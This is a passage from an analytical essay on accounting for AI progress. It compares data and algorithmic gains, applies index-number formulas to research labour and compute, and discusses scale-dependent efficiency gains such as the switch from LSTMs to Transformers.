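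Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example is weaker than it looks. Qwen3's training set was larger as well as better, so extra compute accounts for part of the improvement. He also acknowledges that the new data resembles the tests. A model trained on thousands of exam-style questions may improve more on a benchmark index than in ordinary use.

He proposed a direct test, training old and new recipes on old and new text with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, did this with public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest text collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest contained pages selected with a classifier trained to predict which ones would improve a model.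 The experiment scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years (1.51-fold per year), and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold per year). This is good evidence for Millidge's claim, at least for small models.

But the two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold improvement, whereas moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 gave about 15-fold over the period, or 1.57-fold a year. If we credit data with its full 12-fold gain, recipes add only 1.25-fold. If we credit recipes with their full 3.7-fold gain, data adds about fourfold. Data's share of the combined gain, measured in logarithms, is therefore between 52% and 92%, and its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 72%.

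In the yearly figures from Genewein and colleagues, compute grows 3.75-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. We can see how this affects the wider accounts by assuming that the experiment's proportions apply to those figures.

| Treatment of better data | Compute | Better data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the residual | 55% | not separated | 45%, including data |
| An input; methods get their full gain | 55% | 23% | 22% |
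| An input; average of the two orders | 55% | 33% | 13% |
| An input; data gets its full gain | 55% | 42% | 4% |

The estimated share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms could thus fall from the headline figure of nearly half to about an eighth, without any change in the models.

The proportions may be quite different at the frontier, where the largest training runs are probably tens of millions of times larger than the experiment's. Large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and a developer who filters too strictly runs out of text and has to repeat the same pages dozens of times. Many improvements in methods also help mainly by keeping large training runs stable or fitting them into memory, which barely benefits small runs. On the other hand, the experiment included no synthetic data and no work by paid experts, so it left out much of what Millidge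 had in mind.

The measured quality of a dataset also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 Reddit-based collection, possibly because knowledge of patents doesn't help with questions in everyday English. Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical use rather than prediction loss. If so, a residual estimated from loss already includes less of the progress that comes from better data.

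Byrnes roughly divides the fall in cost between GPT-2 and Karpathy's 2026 model into a factor of 8 from better data, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimising the code for the hardware and 6 from cheaper hardware. On these figures, data accounts for 45% of the gain not due to cheaper hardware. He chose the factors to see whether his account could fit the total, so they aren't an independent estimate.

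It is also unclear whether better data is an input at all. Jorgenson and Griliches treated improvements that have a cost as inputs and left only free improvements in the residual. By that rule, a practice environment that a laboratory buys is clearly an input, but a better filter is harder to classify. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, so the improvement came mainly from better selection methods, which researchers had to discover just as they had to discover better architectures. It seems reasonable to count purchased data as an input to the capability stage and a new filter as an output of the research stage. Much of the "data progress" in the experiment would then count as algorithmic progress, though of a limited kind, since one can only filter a fixed archive so well.

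### Researchers, engineers and their tools

Measures of research labour are cruder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites one estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and another that headcount across AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT. Both fall within the two- to threefold range that Cunningham and colleagues report. This agreement makes the headcount estimates more credible, but they include salespeople and lawyers, and a laboratory with a new product may hire more of them than researchers.

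Even among technical staff, a year's work by a newly hired engineer may add less to research than one by someone who has run large experiments, but it may add more if the laboratory has plenty of ideas and nobody to implement them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and to count researchers and engineers separately.

One could use those numbers to repeat the schooling correction. Suppose a laboratory has 100 senior researchers paid $1 million each and 300 engineers paid $400,000 each, and a year later it has 150 researchers and 770 engineers. Headcount has grown 2.3-fold, but at the first year's pay rates the wage bill has risen from $220 million to $458 million, so quality-adjusted labour has grown about 2.1-fold. Using headcount would exaggerate the growth of research effort and make research look less productive than it was. The method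 depends on the quality of the pay data, and rivals bidding for a few famous researchers can raise their pay without making them more useful.

AI tools change how much an hour of human work produces. If headcount grows 2.3-fold and coding agents double each person's output over the same year, effective labour grows 4.6-fold. An analyst can record the doubling as better labour or count the agents as a separate input, but doing both would count the same gain twice. Analysts can't infer this change from pay, as they could with the value of schooling, because the laboratory may keep its engineers' salaries the same and spend the extra money on running the agents.

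### How laboratories divide their compute

Because both stages use chips, the accounts also depend on how a laboratory divides its compute between them. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. It started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total.

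Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models released up to early 2025. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low ends of these ranges give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, so the central estimate of roughly $500 million for all the models is imprecise. The reports also came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Still, final runs would have had to cost several times the central estimate to reach half of the budget.

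Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

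MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo family of video models. Denain and Wu could only narrow the training cost of one of these, Hailuo 02, to between $5 million and $51 million. MiniMax fits the expectation that followers would devote more of their compute to final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere, but Z.ai doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues also cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models, so the pattern doesn't seem limited to OpenAI.

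Final runs' share of spending can understate their share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run. If final runs achieve 30% utilisation and everything else achieves 15%, final runs that take 10% of the money perform 18% of the operations.

The division can also shift from year to year, which matters more for growth accounting than its level. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's operations grow at that rate while the share going to final runs falls from 20% to 10%, training compute grows 1.65-fold and compute for everything else grows 3.7-fold. An analyst who used the number of chips as a stand-in for training compute would then underestimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency by half.

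Something like this may have happened in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but the compute used for development probably grew, since OpenAI's projected research and development compute spending rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total also covers serving customers, so it is weak evidence of how fast compute for either development or final training runs is growing.

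The compute that laboratories use to run models as researchers and programmers is the least visible part. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for its share of research spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute separately for pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and serving customers. It rates this as fairly feasible because companies already track compute closely to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the categories, for instance whether an agent that writes code for an experiment counts as internal use or as part of the experiment.

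## Adding unlike inputs together

A laboratory that has counted its researchers and its chips still has to combine them into a single figure for research effort. It can't simply add them, because the growth of the sum depends on the unit used to count chips. Suppose the laboratory goes from 100 researchers to 200 and from 100,000 chips to 400,000. Counting chips individually gives about fourfold growth, because chips make up nearly all of the total. Counting them in batches of 100,000 gives a rise from 101 to 204, or about twofold growth.

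Weighting each input by its price removes this problem, because a batch of 100,000 chips costs 100,000 times as much as one chip. But prices change, and compute tends to get cheaper while salaries don't, so statisticians have to choose which year's prices to use.

### Five index formulas

Let q be the quantity of an input, p its price and s its share of total spending, with 0 and 1 marking the first and second year. Σ means a sum over all inputs. Diewert and Fox (2019), in *Productivity Indexes and National Statistics*, give four common formulas for the growth of a group of quantities:

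Laspeyres = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

ln(Törnqvist) = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(q₁/q₀)

The Laspeyres index values both years' inputs at the first year's prices, and the Paasche index values them at the second year's. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. The Törnqvist index averages the inputs' logarithmic growth rates, weighting each by its average share of spending.

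A fifth formula, the Divisia index, updates the weights continuously:

growth of Divisia index at time t = Σ s(t) × growth of q at time t

Integrating this over the whole period gives the total change. Since nobody records spending continuously, statisticians approximate the Divisia index by chaining indexes for short periods.

We can apply these formulas to the laboratory above by counting compute in units of 1,000 chips, so that it rises from 100 units to 400. In the first year, a researcher and a unit of compute each cost 1.0, and the laboratory spends 100 on each input. In the second year, a researcher costs 1.2 and a unit of compute costs 0.6, so the laboratory spends 240 on each.

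Laspeyres = (200 + 400) / (100 + 100) = 3.00

Paasche = (240 + 240) / (120 + 60) = 2.67

Fisher = √(3.00 × 2.67) = 2.83

Törnqvist = √2 × √4 = 2.83

The Laspeyres index is the highest because it values compute, the faster-growing input, at its old, higher price. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes usually differ slightly, but they are equal here because each input accounts for half of the spending in both years.

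Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples over the same period. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it equals ln 3 divided by the natural logarithm of the chosen index.

| Measure of research effort | Growth | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 2.00× | 1.58 |
| Paasche | 2.67× | 1.12 |
| Fisher or Törnqvist | 2.83× | 1.06 |
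| Laspeyres | 3.00× | 1.00 |
| Compute only | 4.00× | 0.79 |

If research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, progress speeds up when the return is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. An analyst who counted only people would therefore predict acceleration, and one who counted only compute would predict a slowdown.

### Which formula to trust

Economists call an index exact for a production function if it gives the true growth in what the inputs can produce, provided that the producer minimises costs. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of researchers and compute. If researchers rise from 100 to 200 and compute from 100 to 400, effort rises from 100 to √(200 × 400), or about 283. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes both give this answer and can be calculated without knowing the function, while the Laspeyres index is 6% too high.

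In 1976 Erwin Diewert extended this idea to flexible functions, which can match the level, slopes and curvature of any smooth constant-returns function at a given point. These functions don't fix in advance how easily one input can replace another. Diewert called an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible function. The Törnqvist index is exact for the translog function, in which the logarithm of output is quadratic in the logarithms of the inputs. The Fisher index is exact for the square root of a quadratic function of the inputs.

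Diewert points out in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021) that the Cobb–Douglas and constant-elasticity functions, which economists often use, are not flexible. The constant-elasticity function makes every pair of inputs equally easy to substitute, so it can't describe a laboratory where compute replaces junior engineers more easily than senior researchers. Nobody knows how easily compute can replace people in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this as inconclusive, but a superlative index doesn't require an estimate.

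Superlative indexes approximate one another closely when prices and quantities change little, but they can diverge when changes are large, and AI inputs often double or quadruple in a year. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, calculated American GDP growth between 1987 and 2019 from data on 63 industries. When he used only the first and last years, the Törnqvist index gave 2.35% a year, the Fisher index 2.89%, and an extreme member of the superlative family 5.36%. When he chained the yearly indexes, the same formulas gave 2.40%, 2.40% and 2.56%.

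Chaining helps even the simpler formulas. A Laspeyres index that keeps 1987 prices throughout gives 3.76% a year, compared with 2.48% when chained. Prices fell by far the most for computers and electronics, so an index that uses old prices gives far too much weight to their rising output. An analyst who valued a laboratory's compute at prices from several years ago would make the same mistake.

### Spending shares as weights

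Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each research input by its share of spending. They start from a laboratory that chooses its inputs X to reach a given level of research effort R at the lowest cost. At the cheapest combination, for every input i,

pᵢ = μ × (∂R/∂Xᵢ)

The derivative is the extra research effort from one more unit of the input, and μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort, which is the same for every input.

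Multiplying by Xᵢ gives the spending on that input. Dividing by total spending cancels μ:

Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ)Xᵢ / Σ (∂R/∂Xⱼ)Xⱼ

With constant returns to scale, the denominator equals R, by a result called Euler's theorem. The spending share Sᵢ then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to input i. Since the growth of R is the sum of each input's elasticity times its growth,

growth of research effort = Σ Sᵢ × growth of Xᵢ

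Assuming constant returns is only a choice of units here, because nobody observes research effort directly. If doubling every input less than doubles the rate of discovery, the shortfall appears as a lower return to research.

The formula holds at each moment. Over a longer period, using average shares and logarithmic growth rates gives the Törnqvist index. Using the first year's shares and percentage growth instead gives the Laspeyres index, which is 3.00 in the example (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 300% = 200% growth).

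The shares matter only if the inputs grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With this as labour's share, if staff grows 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, research effort grows 2.9-fold. Giving labour two-thirds of the weight lowers this only to 2.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold growth, which is reasonable for people and experimental compute but could be too low once laboratories spend heavily on AI research labour.

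The cost-minimisation assumption is less likely to hold for an AI laboratory than for a firm that can adjust its inputs every week. Suppose a chip shortage keeps compute's share of spending at 50% when its true elasticity is 0.7. Research effort in the worked example would then have grown 3.25-fold instead of 2.83-fold, and the return to research would be 0.93 instead of 1.06. Timing causes a similar problem. Oulton notes that firms probably decide on investment less often than on working hours. If a laboratory reserves chips long in advance, its spending shares this quarter may partly reflect last year's plans.

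Cunningham and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't depend on spending. A laboratory could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If they expected 1.3 times as much progress from doubling researchers and 1.5 times as much from doubling compute, compute's weight would be about 61%. The answers would be guesses, but chip shortages and old contracts wouldn't distort them as they distort spending.

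### Why no existing deflator fits

The same result can be written in terms of spending. Total spending is the sum of price times quantity, so its growth has two parts:

growth of spending = Σ Sᵢ × growth of pᵢ + Σ Sᵢ × growth of Xᵢ

The second sum is the growth of research effort, and therefore

growth of research effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

This form is convenient because a laboratory may publish its total research spending but not how many chips and researchers it has. In the example, spending rises from 200 to 480, or 2.4-fold. The Törnqvist price index is √(1.2 × 0.6) = 0.85, and dividing 2.4 by 0.85 gives 2.83 again.

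Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing price index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not. In the example, deflating by wages gives twofold growth in research effort, and deflating by the price of compute gives fourfold growth. Deflating by a general inflation rate of 3% gives 2.33-fold growth and a return to research of 1.30, well above the correct 1.06.

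A single price index for the whole industry wouldn't suit every laboratory, because laboratories divide their spending differently. One that spends 80% of its research budget on compute has much lower input inflation than one that spends 40%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask each laboratory to publish its total research spending and a deflator it builds itself. Outsiders would need to see how the laboratory priced its compute, since the price per chip and the price per operation can move differently.

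Even the growth of compute alone is quite uncertain. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion. The quantity of compute would have doubled if its price fell 10%, or grown 2.6-fold if its price fell 30%.

### When the path matters

A Divisia index can give different totals for two laboratories that start and finish with identical inputs and prices. It weights each input's growth by that input's share of spending at the time, so the order in which inputs and prices change can affect the total.

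Suppose the laboratory in the example buys all its extra compute before prices change. While prices are constant, a Divisia index grows at the same rate as spending, which rises from 200 to 500, or 2.5-fold. The price change doesn't affect the index because quantities stay the same. The laboratory then hires 100 researchers at the new prices, which raises its spending from 360 to 480, or 1.33-fold. Overall, the index grows 2.5 × 1.33 = 3.33-fold.

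If it hires first, spending rises from 200 to 300, or 1.5-fold. After prices change, the extra compute raises spending from 300 to 480, or 1.6-fold, and the total is only 2.40. The return to research is 0.91 if compute comes first and 1.25 if hiring comes first. (The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are also special cases of the Divisia index, in which both inputs change together, either before or after prices do.)

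According to Oulton, the path makes no difference for a producer that has constant returns and always optimises. Such a laboratory would not have followed either path above unless its production function had changed. With constant returns, the cheapest ratio of compute to researchers depends only on their relative price, yet the first laboratory quadrupled that ratio before prices changed. Either it was temporarily away from its cheapest combination, or its production function had changed.

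These two explanations require different treatment. If the laboratory bought its compute early because of a delivery schedule, and effort is still the square root of researchers times compute, then effort truly grew 2.83-fold on both paths. A Törnqvist index comparing only the first and last years gives that figure, but an index chained through the middle does not. Frequent chaining can therefore make the estimate worse when purchases come in large blocks.

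If compute's share rose because better models had made it more useful for research, there may be no single correct figure for input growth, since the figure can depend on whether we judge the inputs by the old or the new way of doing research. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, define an input index for each year's technology and show that, for translog functions, the Törnqvist index equals the mean of the two years' indexes. Their result holds for any returns to scale and allows technical change to favour one input over another. The mean is a reasonable compromise, but it can hide a large difference between the two indexes.

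Path dependence is a concern for leading laboratories because their research spending can change quickly. At OpenAI, the share of research compute going to internal coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. Figures for the start and end of such a period can't show whether the share rose steadily or jumped in the last month. Quarterly or monthly figures would help, and a large gap between the chained index and the two-date index would be a reason not to rely on either.

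### Measuring productivity from prices

Economists can also estimate productivity without measuring quantities. Diewert and Fox divide revenue growth by an output price index to get output growth, and cost growth by an input price index to get input growth. Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

productivity growth = change in (revenue / cost) × (input price index / output price index)

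Suppose a company that runs AI models pays 30% less per unit of computation than a year ago and charges a quarter as much for the same task. If its ratio of revenue to cost hasn't changed, its productivity has grown by a factor of 0.7/0.25, or 2.8. Jorgenson and Griliches used this calculation without a profit term, which is correct if that ratio stays constant.

This method can't measure productivity in the research stage, because laboratories don't sell algorithmic discoveries at a posted price, but it does suit the running of finished models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) applies it to prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The paper multiplies the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token price, then estimates how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell. Using the cost of the whole benchmark matters because reasoning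 models may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

To remove the effect of competition, they look separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so hosts can charge little markup. They then also remove the effect of falling hardware prices. The table shows their results for GPQA Diamond and for a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, with 90% intervals in brackets.

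| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithmic residual | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 48% on the mathematics problems. The study had too few open-weight models to calculate this share for a third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

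The two residuals agree closely, but they depend on which models the study includes. The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues defend this by arguing that customers generally want the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of the excluded models may have been aiming for something else, such as speed. But removing models that failed to improve on earlier ones also makes the study more likely to find progress. When every open-weight model is included, the GPQA residual is 0.85, which would mean algorithms got slightly worse, although the interval extends to 1.7. The mathematics residual falls to 1.9.

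The hardware adjustment is less important. Gundlach and colleagues multiply by 0.7, assuming that the price of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year. But according to the title of the Epoch AI article they cite, performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, which means the price falls by only 23%. Using 23% would raise the residual on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5.

Changes in profit margins could have a larger effect. Open-weight hosting is competitive, but a price war can still reduce margins as a market grows. If revenue fell from 1.5 times cost to 1.1 times cost over a year, the true GPQA residual would be 2.4 instead of 3.2.

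An outside comparison also supports a lower estimate. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as similar to their own result, but if the gain took two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

"Algorithmic" again includes better data and distillation, as well as savings that developers get by using more compute in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute to train a model can cut the compute needed to run it about tenfold. Developers can therefore lower running costs without any new discovery by training a small model for much longer. The price-side residual counts this saving as algorithmic progress because it leaves out the cost of training, so the residual's similarity to the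 threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency is weak evidence that either figure is right.

How fast the price falls also varies with capability. When Gundlach and colleagues group all models by GPQA score, the price falls 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest techniques such as distillation may help more at high levels of capability. An average across the groups would be a poor guide to the cost of running the best or the simplest models.

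## When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some methods do, but others save a small share of compute in small runs and a large share in large ones, so their measured gain depends on the scale of the run. Epoch AI notes that earlier work mostly left this out.

### Why the gain can grow with compute

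A scaling law with compute as its only input has the form

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss and C is training compute. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. A and α depend on the training method, while E depends only on the text.

Suppose a model trained with a new method on C operations reaches the same loss as one trained with the old method on f × C operations. Then f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain, and

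A_old × (f × C)^(−α_old) = A_new × C^(−α_new)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain rises with compute even if nobody improves the method further.

The most important real case is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can access all earlier tokens directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports fitted exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The power on C is therefore 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by more than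 200. The fitted curves cross near 10¹³ operations, far below the runs in the experiment, and the LSTM would be the better choice below that point.

An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the same possibility for capability indexes but leaves testing it to future work because that would require measuring progress at several fixed compute budgets.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress

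Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which innovations account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and measure the effect. They compared how much compute each variant of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the gains were small. Normalising the network's internal values before each attention step instead of after gave a gain of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, gave 1.67 over a simpler one. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

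These gains didn't multiply. For four changes that separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An ablation similarly puts an old component into a design built around a new one, which exaggerates the new component's value. A laboratory that multiplies the gains from its separate tests could overstate its progress for the same reason.

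Adding published estimates for better text, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, raised the total to about 76. A factor of about 290 remained unexplained.

In the next experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers of different sizes on the same collection of web text. The models ranged from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one loss threshold and 29 times as efficient at a lower, more demanding one.

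The 2017-style and modern Transformers had similar exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the post-2017 components as equally useful at every scale. If that small difference is real, though, the modern components' advantage would nearly double as compute increased a millionfold. This effect is minor compared with the one in the LSTM comparison, but it shows that a difference of 0.004 between exponents can matter over a long extrapolation.

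A second scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues implied that, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. Assuming the 2022 law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the 2020 rule wastes. By their formula, the two rules are almost equally good near 10¹⁹ operations, but the newer one has a 3.7-fold advantage at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023. The calculation assumes that developers switched from the first rule to the second, which nobody has established for many models.

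Extrapolated to 2023, the pieces add up as follows.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the 2020 scaling rule | 352× | 72% |
| Change to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, mainly mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave a total of 6,930, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. The total halved between versions while the share barely changed, so the share is the firmer finding.

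The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. It implies a 2.1-fold yearly gain, compared with 2.8-fold in the original estimate. Better text, better tokenisers or many small unrecorded improvements could explain the gap, but so could an error in the LSTM's exponent. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the extrapolation extends to about 65,000 times that.

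To test this, Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25% while holding the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the literature estimate falls well within that range. In both cases the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

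Gundlach and colleagues probably err in the other direction on mixture-of-experts, which they give a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites estimates of a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations in one study and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ in another. In both, the gain grows with compute. A comment on *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that other studies find smaller gains because mixture-of-experts and dense models need very different amounts of text per active parameter, and a comparison that doesn't give each its best amount will understate the difference. With a 7-fold gain instead of a twofold one, the total would be about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share about 97%.

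At 10¹⁶ operations, the same sequence of innovations improves efficiency only about 20-fold. A developer who stayed at that scale would therefore have gained less from a decade of better algorithms than from the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over the same period.

The choice of reference method matters as much as the choice of scale. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute but the same method. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues assume needs twice as much compute as the mixture-of-experts model at every scale. An analyst who uses an old enough baseline can therefore find rapid algorithmic progress even when the algorithms haven't changed.

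### Small experiments can mislead

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar division in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, before these scaling runs. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute. A compute-dependent innovation helps little or does harm at low compute, and its main benefits appear as compute grows.

They first estimated gains from published results. In the translation tests from the paper that introduced the Transformer, the smaller version matched or beat a system trained with 23 times as much compute, and the larger version performed about as well as one trained with 52 times as much. They estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times from the Transformer and 7 to 11 times from mixture-of-experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent changes they examined, such as layer normalisation and rotary position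 encoding, each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. A gain of 2 means that the altered model reached a given loss in half as many steps as the baseline.

| Change | Classed as | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing intermediate results | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
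| Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of the above, with a faster implementation of attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes were harmful in the smaller model and nearly neutral in the larger one. A researcher who tested them only at the smaller size would have discarded them. The "independent" gains also depended on scale, and their combined value fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If that decline continued, little of the gain would remain in frontier models, but Gundlach and colleagues' nearly parallel curves for old and new Transformers suggest that it doesn't continue.

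Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and training the larger model fully would have taken about 600,000 steps. One result also looks wrong, because the larger model with sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1, not 0.96. The classification of the Transformer is more reliable because Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs support it directly.

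### Measuring at the old scale or the new one

Economists met this problem when they compared technologies that suit different combinations of inputs. The choice resembles the one between Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, because one can measure a shift in technology at the old inputs or at the new:

shift at old inputs = F_new(old inputs) / F_old(old inputs)

shift at new inputs = F_new(new inputs) / F_old(new inputs)

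Caves and colleagues built their productivity indexes on such comparisons and named them after Sten Malmquist, who had proposed a related index for consumption in 1953. According to Färe, Grifell-Tatjé and colleagues, in *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, the two versions can disagree even about whether productivity rose or fell. They are guaranteed to agree only if the technology shifts by the same proportion whatever the inputs. Later economists suggested taking the geometric mean of the two, the version that can be related to the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes.

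The problem also arises outside AI. Färe and colleagues mention studies of Spanish savings banks and Norwegian ferries in which the technologies of different years seemed to cross, as the LSTM and Transformer curves do. The Malmquist index also suits AI laboratories because it requires no prices or assumption that anyone minimises costs. The only change needed is to express the shift as a reduction in compute.

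Tom Davidson, who helped to introduce the compute-equivalent gain, gives an example with invented numbers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The company's scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. At the new scale, the gain is therefore

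10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) = 3.3

The company could instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. In the example, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, so the gain at the old scale is 2.5. The geometric mean of the two gains is √(3.3 × 2.5), or about 2.9.

| Question | Where to measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did better algorithms save in training the 2026 model? | New scale | 3.3× |
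| How much would they have helped a developer whose compute stayed at 10²⁵? | Old scale | 2.5× |
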